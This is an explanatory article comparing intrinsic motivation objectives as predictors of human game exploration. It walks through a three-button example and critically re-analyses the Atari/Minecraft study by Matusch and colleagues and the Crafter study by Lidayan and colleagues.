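# Which intrinsic motivation objective best predicts how humans explore novel games

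## What the candidate objectives are and how they are fitted to behaviour

Intrinsic motivation is the motivation to do something for its own sake. Unfamiliar games bring it out. A person who opens a game with no score, instructions or stated goal usually still presses keys, walks into walls, opens whatever will open, and returns to some places but not others. Researchers have proposed many intrinsic rewards, also called intrinsic objectives, which are quantities computed from the player's own experience and not from any points the game awards. The question is which of them best predicts the player's choices.

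The experimental results so far conflict. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) lists studies of people in which novelty, surprise, information gain, the rate of learning progress and empowerment each described behaviour successfully. To weigh these results, readers need exact definitions, because "new", "surprising" and "informative" are close to synonyms in ordinary speech. They also need to know how a researcher gets from a formula to a claim about a person.

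*How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2008) calls a motivation intrinsic if it depends on comparing a stimulus with other stimuli, past or present, and not on what the stimuli mean. Looking for surprising situations is intrinsically motivated in this sense, unlike looking for food. The criterion goes back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who in the 1960s grouped novelty, surprisingness, complexity and ambiguity together as "collative" properties because they all depend on such comparisons. A motive can therefore be internal without being intrinsic. The paper gives the example of a child who works hard at homework because it should lead to a dream job, which is an extrinsic motive because the homework serves something else. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) adds that an extrinsic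 reward is a fixed function of the environment, whatever the agent has been through before. For example, a coin gives the same reward on every visit, while a reward for finding a new room depends on whether the agent has already been there.

### Six quantities

A state, s, describes the player's situation, a is an action, and s′ is the next state. The researcher decides what a state includes, such as a position on a map, a list of items carried, or the whole screen image. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.

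Novelty is how rarely the player has met a state so far. Oudeyer and Kaplan write it as

r(s) = C · (1 − P(s))

where P(s) is the player's running estimate of how probable s is and C is a constant. Other researchers use other functions of the visit count, but all of them fall as visits accumulate. The idea that novelty attracts is Berlyne's, with a qualification that turned out to matter: Berlyne thought that an intermediate degree of novelty was the most rewarding, somewhere between the familiar and the completely new.

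State entropy describes a whole stretch of play and not a single visit. It is Claude Shannon's 1948 measure of uncertainty, applied to the states a player passes through:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of time the player spends in state s. The total is high when the player visits many states and divides their time evenly among them. Researchers call it input entropy when the states are screen images.

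Surprise is how improbable an outcome was, given the state and action before it:

−log₂ p(s′ | s, a)

Surprise, which is also on Berlyne's list, can be measured in bits. A certain outcome carries 0 bits, and an outcome with a one-in-four chance carries 2. Roboticists often use prediction error instead, the distance between what a program predicted and what its sensors then registered. Surprise is easy to confuse with novelty. *Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, 2023) separates them with two sequences of letters. In one, the pattern AAAB repeats forever. In the other, each letter is drawn at random, with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of B. B is the rarer letter in both, so it is the more novel. It is also the more surprising letter in the random sequence, but in the repeating one a listener who has learned the pattern expects each B when it comes.

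Information gain is how much an observation changes what the player believes about the workings of the game. One common version is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the player's estimated probabilities after the observation and before it:

Σ p_new log₂ (p_new / p_old)

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took the underlying idea from Shannon's work and applied it to experiments meant for learning about the world rather than reaching a decision. Oudeyer and Kaplan write information gain as a fall in entropy, or uncertainty before minus uncertainty after. If a player updates by the rules of probability, this measure equals the divergence between their old and new beliefs on average, but not for every event. An unexpected result can leave the player less certain than before, which makes the fall in entropy negative, whereas the divergence is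 never negative.

Learning progress is how fast the player's predictions are improving:

mean error some time ago − mean error lately

Oudeyer and Kaplan present learning progress as a way to produce Berlyne's preference for intermediate novelty without anyone having to decide how much novelty is enough. Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the earliest formal version in 1991. His agent makes a prediction, sees the outcome, updates its predictor, and then measures how much better the updated predictor does on the same case. Simply comparing errors over time does not work, as Oudeyer and Kaplan show with a robot that first tries to predict the movements of a leaf in the wind and then turns to a white wall, where its errors drop sharply even though it has learnt nothing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, therefore had their robot sort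 its experience into regions of similar situations and track error separately within each. A second variety that matters for games measures improvement at a goal the player has set, rather than improvement in prediction.

Empowerment is the odd one out. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what it later senses:

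E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

I is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about the action from seeing its outcome, and the maximum is taken over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate the intuition with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, divides empowerment into variety and controllability. It is high where many different things can happen and the agent decides which. Empowerment is usually calculated over sequences of several actions. In the grid maze that Klyubin's group used, an agent could move in one of four directions or stay put at each step, so there were 5ⁿ sequences of n steps. Because the maze had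 no randomness, the empowerment of a square was the logarithm of the number of squares the agent could end up on after n steps.

Salge and colleagues state that empowerment was not meant as a method of exploration. It ranks states once the agent knows how its surroundings behave, and an agent in a high-empowerment state would have no incentive to leave, even if it knew nothing about the rest of the world. They describe it as a complement to curiosity measures, not a competitor. This makes it a slightly odd candidate for predicting how people explore new games, but the formula allows the comparison, and researchers have made it.

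### Three buttons

The differences are easiest to see in a game small enough to work out by hand. A player stands in front of three buttons. Button 1 always leads to room X and button 2 always to room Y. Button 3 leads to one of four other rooms with equal probability. After every visit, the player returns to the buttons.

Suppose the player starts with no idea which of the six rooms any button leads to, and learns by counting where each press leads. Gruaz and colleagues give the initial even spread over outcomes the same weight as one real observation, so it matters less as the player gains experience. For the buttons, this rule gives the following figures.

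| Press | Surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Button 1, first press | 2.58 | 0.64 |
| Button 1, second press | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Button 1, eleventh press | 0.11 | 0.0004 |
| Button 3, after 100 presses spread evenly over its four rooms | 2.00 | 0.0002 |

Both columns fall at first. Later they diverge on button 3, which still gives 2 bits of surprise at every press although the player has nothing left to learn about it. A player who seeks surprise will therefore end up pressing button 3 forever. Machine-learning researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because an agent rewarded for its prediction errors may never leave a screen of random static.

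Seeking information gain avoids the trap, since the gain from every button falls to zero as the player learns the odds. Seeking learning progress also avoids it. In the long run, the player's average prediction error falls from 2.58 bits to zero on buttons 1 and 2, and from 2.58 to 2.00 bits on button 3. Once these errors level off, no button offers further progress. Neither objective then gives the player a reason to prefer one button to another, and a person would presumably stop playing.

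State entropy is highest when the player visits all six rooms equally often, which gives log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. To do this, the player presses button 3 two thirds of the time and each of the other two buttons a sixth of the time. A novelty-seeker drifts towards the same proportions by always choosing whatever they have seen least. Both players keep using all three buttons, and both keep returning to button 3 however well they know it.

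The empowerment of the spot in front of the buttons is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, because there are three buttons and the room the player reaches always identifies the one they pressed. The four random rooms add nothing to it. Subtraction gives the same figure. If the player presses each button equally often, the entropy of the room reached is 2.25 bits, and subtracting the 0.67 bits due to chance leaves 1.58.

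The mixture that gives each button a third of the presses is only a device for scoring the spot, not a prediction of what somebody who seeks empowerment will do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about the maximising distribution in a closely related version of the formula. What an empowerment-seeker does depends on the rooms. If X were a sealed cell and Y had eight doors to eight different places, X would score zero and Y would score 3 bits, so an empowerment-seeker who knew about the doors would press button 2. Gruaz and colleagues call the measure "naive empowerment" when the agent has to work from its own estimates. Under their counting rule, a room in which the player has tried nothing scores zero, because as far as the player can tell every action there has the same spread of outcomes.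 This is a serious handicap for a newcomer to a game, and anybody who fits empowerment to human play has to decide how much the human already knew.

### From a formula to a claim about people

There are three ways to test an objective against behaviour, and they differ a great deal in how much they can establish.

The crudest method uses one total per player. A researcher records everyone's play, computes a total such as the entropy of the states each player visited, and checks whether players with higher totals also discovered more. With artificial agents, the researcher can check whether agents with higher totals behave more like people. This method doesn't require a model of how players make each choice, which may be impossible to write down for a rich video game. But a high total is poor evidence that the player was seeking what it measures. Someone who presses the three buttons at random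 collects 2.25 bits of state entropy, 87% of the maximum, while the committed surprise-seeker on button 3 gets only 2 bits. The random player would therefore look like the keener explorer despite having no objective. Skill can also raise the total, since a player who survives longer sees more places whatever they were seeking.

Regression works on single choices. For each moment of decision the researcher reconstructs what the player had seen up to then, computes how much novelty, surprise or information gain each available option promised, and estimates how strongly each of these raised the chance that the player took the option. Several objectives can go into one regression, and each gets its own weight. Most such analyses need a rule that turns values into probabilities, because people are not consistent, and the usual one is softmax:

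P(a) = exp(β · Q(a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(b))

Q(a) is the value of option a, the sum runs over all the options, and β sets how closely choices follow values. Suppose a player values surprise and knows the odds, so the three buttons are worth 0, 0 and 2 bits. With β at 0 they press button 3 a third of the time, with β at 1 about 79% of the time, and with β at 3 almost always. Q can be the immediate payoff alone or also include payoffs the player expects later, which matters in games where a dull corridor leads to an interesting room.

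Regression cannot separate objectives whose values rise and fall together in the data. At the start of a game, the untried option tends to be the most novel, the least predictable and the most informative, so a researcher who looks only at the first few minutes may find that any of the three objectives fits.

The most demanding test compares complete models. Each candidate objective becomes a simulated player who learns the game, values options by that objective alone (or by a mixture) and chooses by softmax. The researcher then calculates the model's likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the person's whole sequence of actions, given at every step what that person had seen and done. Suppose a player who knows the odds presses 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3. Random pressing gives that sequence a probability of one in 729. A surprise-seeker with β at about 0.69 makes it exactly four times as probable.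 Over hundreds of actions such ratios become very large, and one model usually ends up with a much higher likelihood than the others.

A model that fits the data much better than its rivals may still be wrong, because adding parameters nearly always improves the fit, if only by capturing noise. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) gives the extreme example of a model with one parameter for every choice, each set to the choice the person made. This model fits perfectly but explains nothing. Cross-validation addresses the problem directly by fitting the model to part of the data and scoring it on another part. Where that is impractical, researchers instead subtract a penalty from its score for each parameter.

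Two models can also be impossible to tell apart in a particular game. The surprise-seeker with β at 0.69 presses button 3 two thirds of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, which are the proportions that maximise state entropy. If an entropy-seeker draws buttons at random in these proportions, no amount of data from players who know the game can distinguish the two models. Adding a fourth button that leads at random to the same four rooms as button 3 would separate them. The noisy surprise-seeker would then spend four fifths of their presses on the random buttons, while the entropy-seeker would still spend only two thirds. Gruaz and colleagues propose choosing experimental environments in which rival objectives lead to behaviour as different as possible.

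Model recovery catches such cases. The researcher simulates players from each model, fits all the models to the simulated data, and counts how often the model that generated the data fits best. Wilson and Collins did this for five models of how people choose between two slot machines, with 1,000 choices per simulated player. When the simulated players were noisy, the most complex model fit its own data best only 30% of the time. Purely random players were always identified correctly, but the label "random" was right only 54% of the time because many noisy players of other kinds also received it. If a study names a winning objective without this check, readers can't tell how often its method would have picked the wrong one.

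Even when one model clearly fits best, the comparison ranks only the models that were included. Wilson and Collins therefore insist on also simulating the winning model to see whether it behaves like the people it is meant to describe. They cite an example by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which the data came from a simulated learner in a task where the good option turns bad halfway through. A model that repeats its earlier choices and ignores reward fitted these data better than a model that switches after a loss, because learners often repeat their choices. When simulated on its own, however, the repeating model never switched to the option that had become better.

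## Atari and Minecraft: which objective tracks similarity to human players

The first direct comparison of several of these objectives with human play came from machine learning. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) tested which of state entropy, information gain and empowerment rises most reliably with an artificial agent's similarity to a human player. They computed one total per player, which is the crudest way to test an objective, and did so only for artificial players. The study is outdated as machine learning, since its learning algorithms date from 2017 and 2018. State entropy ranked first and empowerment last, but this ranking depends heavily on one program that took no actions.

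### Seven agents, four games

Testing an objective usually requires training a new agent to pursue it, which is slow. Matusch and colleagues instead trained a varied set of agents once, recorded everything the agents saw and did, and computed the objectives from the recordings.

Two of the seven agents did not learn. One pressed buttons at random, and the other, the idle agent, never pressed any. The other five used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. One of these, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), was rewarded only with the game's own score. The researchers made the remaining four from two curiosity algorithms, using each in one version with a curiosity reward alone and in another with curiosity plus score.

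The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) rewards surprise. It predicts features of the next image from the current image and the action, and the agent's reward is the prediction error. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced the other algorithm, RND, in which one neural network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed, random network given the same image. The error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as they recur, so using it as the reward works much like rewarding novelty. Burda and colleagues reported better than average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge, a game known to be hard for learning agents. A month later, *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) announced that a different method had solved the game, so the study's agents were already outdated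 on that game when the study appeared.

The comparison used three Atari games and Minecraft Treechop. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders and dodges skulls through many rooms, and points are rare. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of blocks. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among sharks that appear at random. In Treechop, the player has an axe in a three-dimensional landscape and gets a reward for wood. Each agent played 100 million frames of each Atari game. The researchers left the two ICM agents out of Minecraft, where the other agents played 12 million frames each. In total, there were 26 pairings of agent and game and about 2.1 billion steps.

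All the measures depend on a rule for when two moments count as the same state. Matusch and colleagues turned each frame grey, shrank it to 8 by 8 pixels and reduced every pixel to one of four brightness levels. Two frames count as the same state if all 64 pixels match. This works tolerably well for Breakout, where the paddle and ball still show up in the shrunken frame. In Minecraft, a player who stands still and turns the camera produces one new state after another.

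### How the study measured resemblance

Human similarity in this study is the Jaccard index, or intersection over union, of the frames that the agent saw and the frames that human players saw:

similarity = frames seen by both / frames seen by either

If a person saw four different frames and an agent saw six, with two in common, they saw eight between them and the index is 2/8, or 0.25. The index doesn't depend on how often a frame appeared, the order of the frames, or the players' actions. Matusch and colleagues left out actions because their agents played with "sticky" controls, which repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, and the humans did not.

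The values are tiny. The highest in the study is 0.0346, in Breakout, and the best Minecraft agent reached 0.00004. One reason is that the human recordings are smaller than the agents', at roughly 250,000 frames per Atari game and 460,000 for Minecraft. An agent that saw ten million different frames could score at most 0.025 against 250,000 human frames, even if it had seen all of them. So past a certain point, an agent that explores more widely scores as less similar to humans on this index.

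### The three formulas

The researchers calculated state entropy by applying Shannon's formula to the share of an agent's lifetime spent on each image. They used natural logarithms, which changes the unit but not the ranking.

Information gain took more machinery. For every pair of an image x and an action a, the researchers imagined a learner who is unsure how probable each next image is. A Dirichlet distribution describes such a learner's beliefs. It is a probability distribution over possible sets of odds, and it has one number for each outcome. All the numbers start at 1, which makes every set of odds equally believable, and the learner adds 1 to an outcome's number whenever that outcome occurs. Information gain is the total fall in entropy of these beliefs:

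IG = Σ over (x, a) of { H[Dir(1)] − H[Dir(1 + n)] }

where n lists how often each next image followed x and a.

If an action has two possible outcomes but always leads to the first, the total gain is 0.19 natural-log units after one trial, 1.49 after ten and about 3.6 after a hundred. It keeps growing as long as the agent repeats the action. Matusch and colleagues thought this was wrong for their games, where more than 80% of image–action pairs only ever led to one next image, because a certain transition only needs to be seen once. They therefore counted each different transition once, however often it happened, which keeps the gain in the example at 0.19.

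The correlation between information gain and human similarity depended heavily on how transitions were counted. It was −0.36 with raw counts, 0.79 with each transition counted once, and 0.84 with either the logarithm or the square root of the counts. Depending on the formula, information gain ranks last of the three objectives or a close second. The researchers say they chose unique transitions because this worked better in practice, which makes the result weaker evidence for the objective than if they had fixed the formula in advance.

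Their version of empowerment differs from the one Klyubin introduced:

E = I(x′; a | x) = H(a | x) − H(a | x, x′)

This is the same mutual information between action and outcome, averaged over the images the agent met, but without the maximum over action probabilities, so it depends on what the agent habitually does. Matusch and colleagues call it realised empowerment, and distinguish using many options from merely having them. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "on-policy empowerment" and uses "empowerment" only for the maximum. In the three-button game, a player who presses the buttons equally often has a realised empowerment of 1.58 bits, while one who always presses button 1 has zero, even though both could exert the same control from the spot in front of the buttons.

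An agent therefore scores lower on realised empowerment if it settles into a habit, even a good one. In Breakout the random agent has the highest realised empowerment, at 0.404, and RND with score has the lowest of any active agent, at 0.277. The formula also gives zero for any image an agent sees only once, because the agent takes only one action there. This probably explains why the random agent in Minecraft, which swung the camera about, had the highest entropy of all agents and the lowest empowerment of any that moved.

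### The published ranking

Across all 26 pairings, the correlation with human similarity was 0.89 for state entropy, 0.79 for information gain and 0.66 for empowerment. These three objectives correlated less strongly with task reward, the points the game awards, at 0.54, 0.49 and 0.41 respectively. Task reward had a correlation of 0.67 with human similarity. Matusch and colleagues concluded that designers who want agents to behave like people should prefer intrinsic objectives to task reward. Their figures support this for entropy and information gain but not for empowerment, which did no better than task reward.

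The paper also uses a similarity measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which accounts for how often each frame appears. Entropy still led with 0.77, ahead of information gain at 0.67 and empowerment at 0.66, while task reward dropped to 0.26. The three objectives therefore rank in the same order as under the Jaccard index, but the gap between second and third place is different.

Entropy and information gain had a correlation of 0.95, and the researchers inferred that agents trained on either would behave alike. Some of that correlation comes from the formulas. When each transition counts once and most actions have a single outcome, information gain roughly counts the different image–action pairs an agent has tried, and an agent that has tried many pairs has usually seen many images. However, *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) reports that agents trained with a reward for information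 gain explored more thoroughly than agents rewarded for novelty, which is closely related to state entropy. The difference appeared both in small worlds that fit in a table and with Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings from images.

The choice of agents also biased the comparison towards input entropy. Four of the seven agents pursued novelty or surprise, which Matusch and colleagues regard as forms of input entropy, and none pursued empowerment.

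### Leaving out the idle agent

The idle agent sees almost nothing, so its entropy is very low in every game. Its overlap with human players is close to zero because it doesn't move. In a plot of entropy against overlap, it sits alone in the bottom corner, and one outlier among seven points can produce a high correlation.

Matusch and colleagues released their data and code, and the paper lists every agent's totals, so the effect is easy to check. The figures below are recomputed from those totals and do not appear in the paper. For each agent, the calculation multiplies its difference from the average on one measure by its difference on the other. The correlation is the sum of these products divided by the square root of (sum of squared differences on the first measure × the same sum on the second). For Montezuma's Revenge without the idle agent, average similarity is 79.7 ten-thousandths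 and average entropy is 7.55.

| Agent | Similarity (ten-thousandths) | Entropy | Distance from average similarity | Distance from average entropy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69 | 7.18 | −10.7 | −0.37 | 3.95 |
| ICM, curiosity only | 63 | 7.91 | −16.7 | 0.36 | −6.01 |
| RND, curiosity only | 81 | 8.44 | 1.3 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| PPO | 70 | 7.18 | −9.7 | −0.38 | 3.64 |
| ICM with score | 75 | 7.11 | −4.7 | −0.44 | 2.07 |
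| RND with score | 120 | 7.49 | 40.3 | −0.06 | −2.33 |

The products add up to 2.5. The squared distances add up to 2,135 for similarity and 1.40 for entropy, and the square root of 2,135 × 1.40 is 54.7. The correlation is 2.5 / 54.7, or about 0.05. When the idle agent is included, with a similarity of 1 and an entropy of 1.90, the products add up to 384, of which 327 comes from the idle agent, and the correlation rises to the published 0.83.

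The same calculation for every game gives the following, with the published figure first and the recomputed one after the arrow.

| Correlation with human similarity | State entropy | Information gain | Empowerment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.96 → 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.32 | 0.74 → 0.69 |
| Seaquest | 0.89 → 0.62 | 0.90 → 0.68 | 0.44 → −0.74 | 0.37 → 0.07 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 → 0.05 | 0.65 → −0.08 | 0.56 → −0.45 | 0.69 → 0.96 |
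| Minecraft | 0.89 → −0.61 | 0.78 → −0.89 | 0.74 → 0.42 | 0.96 → 0.82 |

The Minecraft row is not very reliable because it rests on only four agents, and the paper rounds their similarities to a single digit. Three of the four are identical as a result, and rounding could even have changed the sign for entropy. The Atari rows are more reliable. Averaged over those three games, entropy and information gain are both just under 0.5, empowerment is −0.29, and task reward is 0.57. On these averages, the intrinsic objectives no longer track human similarity better than task reward does, and entropy no longer leads information gain.

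Dropping the idle agent seems fair, even though Matusch and colleagues included it deliberately as an extreme of naive behaviour. A sensible measure of exploration should score it lowest, but so would any quantity that is near zero when nothing happens, including a plain count of the different frames seen. A low score for the idle agent therefore doesn't show which objective separates a more human-like explorer from a less human-like one.

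The pooled correlations don't make the ranking more reliable. The 0.89 for entropy is the average of the four games' correlations, weighted by the number of agents, so the idle agent affects it through every game. The researchers say that the correlations within single games are not statistically significant and are only for exploratory analysis. The same caution applies to the recomputed figures. Most of task reward's new lead comes from one agent in one game, RND with score in Montezuma's Revenge.

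In Breakout, entropy still has a correlation of 0.82 with human similarity across the five agents that remain when the random and idle agents are excluded. Empowerment tracks human similarity worst in Seaquest, where PPO has the highest empowerment of any agent but resembles people less than every agent except the idle one.

### Whose play counted as human

Matusch and colleagues acknowledge that they had little human data and did not know what instructions the players had received, which could affect how far people pursued the obvious task instead of playing freely. The publications that introduced the two datasets resolve part of this, but the details they report weaken the study.

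The Atari recordings come from *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019). The four players were amateurs who already knew the games. The researchers also paused the game at every frame until the player pressed a key, so players always had time to find a good move. In Montezuma's Revenge, they averaged 38,715 points in 15 minutes, compared with averages of 4,367 and 4,753 for the people in two earlier studies.

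The Minecraft recordings come from *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019). Players on a public server chose a task and earned in-game currency in proportion to their reward. In Treechop, the reward was one point for each unit of wood, up to 64. Most of the recordings show expert-level play. Guss and colleagues also recorded people in Minecraft's open-ended Survival mode, where players set their own goals and earned currency only for time spent. Those recordings would have suited a study of intrinsic motivation much better.

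The comparison therefore measured agents against skilled humans playing for points, in games the Atari players had already learned. That probably explains the 0.96 for task reward in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human players got deep into the level. RND with score collected four times as much reward as the next best agent and also had the greatest overlap with the human players, at 0.0120 against 0.0081 for the runner-up, while its entropy was unremarkable. An agent had to get deep into the level to see what these players saw, and visiting a wide variety of images in the early rooms was not enough.

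Later studies measure resemblance more carefully. *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (2024) finds the Jaccard index useful for measuring playing style in games with many states and little randomness. Breakout fits that description fairly well, Seaquest less well because its sharks are random, and Minecraft hardly at all because it generates new landscapes. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, compared whole sequences of states and actions, using a method that can align sequences that run at different speeds. They also asked people to tell the agents from humans. People easily identified conventional agents but struggled with agents that built their movements from fragments of human demonstrations. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning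 Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) ran a similar test with 22 evaluators. The last two papers used recorded human movements to make agents human-like, so neither provides evidence about which intrinsic objective would do so.

A high correlation means that agents with more varied experience shared more frames with the human players. Even with a perfect measure of resemblance, the correlation would not show whether the human players had varied experience themselves or chose their actions to get it. Matusch and colleagues never computed the three objectives on the human recordings. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, later did so for people playing a different game.

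## Crafter: adults, children and agents in the same open-ended game

Lidayan and colleagues had people play a game with no stated goal and computed state entropy, information gain and empowerment from the players' behavior. Adults and children with higher entropy and empowerment also got further in the game. The 2025 preprint reported no such link for information gain, but the version the researchers published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026 reports one in adults.

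This is more direct evidence about people than the Atari comparison, but it still relates totals to success. The way the researchers defined states and added up the objectives could by itself produce much of the pattern.

### The game and the players

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simpler and faster game similar to Minecraft. The player moves over a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves, and sees only nearby cells. Food, water and energy run down, so the player has to hunt cows, drink from lakes and sleep somewhere safe from zombies. The player can also use wood to build a table, then use more wood at the table to make a pickaxe that can mine stone. Further steps lead to diamonds, which require an iron pickaxe. Hafner marked 22 such steps as achievements. When the player dies, a new episode begins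 in a new random world with an empty inventory. Hafner wanted constant pressure to survive because players in earlier test games could often stay alive by doing nothing, which let agents satisfy an intrinsic objective in degenerate ways.

Lidayan and colleagues made the days longer and removed five advanced actions that did not fit on a handheld controller. Players watched a short video that explained the controls but mentioned no objective. They then played for as long as they liked, up to 20 minutes, without seeing a score.

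The researchers recruited 24 adults at the University of California, Berkeley, and 51 children aged 6 to 12 at a museum. The youngest children struggled with the controller, so the analysis includes only those aged 8 or over. It also excludes anyone who did not finish an episode or who got a lot of help from onlookers. These exclusions left 26 children, with an average age of 9.4. None of the participants had seen Crafter before, but 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, where players also use wood to make pickaxes. The researchers found no large effect of this experience on performance.

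The study also included four kinds of artificial agent. APT's reward is an estimate of state entropy based on the distances between its experiences. NovelD gets a large reward for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory. Lidayan and colleagues treat it as the information-gain agent, but it uses the RND algorithm to judge familiarity, so it is closer to a novelty-seeker. A third agent, called Reward, earned a point the first time it reached each achievement in an episode, and gained or lost 0.1 when its health rose or fell. The fourth acted at random and did nothing 47.5% of the time, to match the pace of the human players. No agent pursued empowerment, because calculating it at this scale would have taken too much computation.

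The researchers trained each of the three learning agents 13 times, for a million steps per run. The agents received labels such as "tree" instead of raw images, since people already know what a tree looks like. The underlying learning algorithm dates from 2018 and the two curiosity rewards from 2021, so the results are weak evidence of what newer agents can do.

### How far everyone got

Lidayan and colleagues scored exploration in five ways. The overall achievement score is the share of all achievements that a player reached at least once. The mean achievement score is the average share per episode, so a player who reaches four achievements in one episode and four different ones in the next has eight overall but a mean of four. Depth is how far the player got along the chain of prerequisites. Breadth is a count of achievements, taken level by level, that stops at the first level the player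 left incomplete. Map coverage is the average share of the world that the player visited per episode.

Adults beat the children on every score except breadth, and they beat both curiosity agents on all five scores. The Reward agents did about as well as adults on the mean achievement score, which is close to what their reward measured. NovelD matched the children on everything except map coverage, where the children beat every agent. APT generally did worse than NovelD.

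According to the preprint, agents also needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach human-like scores. The game ran at about five steps per second, so a full 20-minute session came to roughly 6,000 steps, compared with a million for an agent.

Lidayan and colleagues infer that people have more effective forms of intrinsic motivation than these agents. That is possible, but the people also knew before they started that water is for drinking and that skeletons are dangerous. The agents did not, so an agent with the same motive as a person would still have lagged behind.

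People also differed in how they explored. Breadth and depth were correlated among the children (0.51), mostly because the weakest players were low on both, but not significantly correlated among the adults. Some of the better players kept building on what they had, while others pursued unrelated discoveries. An objective that fits the average player may therefore fit some individuals badly.

### How the researchers calculated the objectives

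A state in this study consists of what is in the cell the player is facing, what the player is carrying, and any rise in health, food, water or energy since the previous moment. Facing a tree while carrying two pieces of wood is a different state from facing a tree while carrying three. The player's position on the map is not part of the state. The researchers also excluded all movements from the calculation to focus on attempts to change something.

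The researchers calculated state entropy from the share of visits that went to each of these states over the whole session.

For information gain, the researchers counted how often the player had taken action a in state s by the end of episode e. If that count is N(e), the gain in the episode is

IG(e) = Σ over (s, a) of { log(1 + N(e)) − log(1 + N(e−1)) } / actions taken in episode e

The logarithm makes repeated tries add less and less. With natural logarithms, the first try of an action in a given state adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth 0.10. The player's final score is the average of IG(e) over all episodes. Matusch and colleagues had also tried a log-count version, but they summed it over an agent's lifetime and did not divide by the number of actions.

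Empowerment here is the sum of every state's full channel capacity, so habitual behaviour doesn't lower a player's score, whereas it would lower the realised empowerment measured in the Atari study. The researchers estimated one-step transition probabilities from each player's experience and assumed that an untried action was equally likely to lead to any state.

### Which objectives went with success

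Three versions of the study report different results for information gain. *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, an early workshop version by Du, Kosoy and colleagues (2023), reported that the objectives consistently correlated with success in both people and intrinsically motivated agents. In the 2025 preprint, only entropy and empowerment correlated with people's achievement scores. In the 2026 version by Lidayan and colleagues, entropy and empowerment correlate with achievement scores in both adults and children, while information gain does so only in adults.

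The 2025 and 2026 versions give the same formula for information gain and analyse the same number of adults and children, so a larger sample cannot account for the change. Samples this small do make such changes likely. A correlation has to reach about 0.40 with 24 adults, or about 0.39 with 26 children, to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is moderate, a small change in the analysis could move the estimate across that threshold. The children's result is therefore weak evidence that information gain matters less to them than entropy does.

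Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children try as many things as adults but are worse at guessing which will work. Most actions in Crafter have no effect in most situations, so a child can gain plenty of information by pressing every button in front of every object and still achieve very little. If this plausible explanation is right, a low correlation between information gain and achievements does not count against information gain as a motive, because a child seeking information would press every button to find out what it does.

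### Success at the game and reasons for acting

A player can reach a high total without seeking what it measures, and in this study doing well at the game probably raises some of the totals automatically.

The state includes the inventory, so nearly every achievement that yields an item makes new states possible. After picking up a first stone, a player can face grass, water, a tree or a cow while carrying it, and each of these counts as a new state. State entropy therefore goes up even if the player only wanted the stone.

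The results from the study's agents support this. The Reward agents were not rewarded for variety or control, yet they reached about the same entropy and empowerment as NovelD. They also had higher entropy than APT, the agent rewarded for entropy. A researcher who saw only the totals would have thought the Reward agents were seeking entropy more than APT was.

APT's low score partly reflects how Lidayan and colleagues defined the game's states. APT learned from everything in view, including wandering cows and the layout of each patch of forest, so it could earn reward from variation that the researchers' measure ignores. They compare this to the noisy TV problem. The result shows that the hypothesis "people seek state entropy" is incomplete until someone specifies the states. It doesn't show that entropy is a poor motive, since APT was maximising the entropy of a different set of states.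 The researchers acknowledge that their calculations are sensitive to this choice and that people may compress the game in better ways.

Adding empowerment up over states creates another link with success, because a player who has been in more states has more terms in the sum. The rule for untried actions makes this worse. Lidayan and colleagues say that treating the outcomes of untried actions as evenly spread corresponds to low empowerment, but in any given state that holds only until the player has tried one action. Suppose the even spread covers 100 states and the player's one action did nothing. The outcome of that action is certain, while an untried action would almost always lead somewhere else, so the outcome would nearly always reveal whether the player had taken the tried action or an untried one. The formula therefore gives the state 0.96 bits, even though the player has only pressed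 one useless button. This value drops to zero only when the player has tried every available action and found that none of them works.

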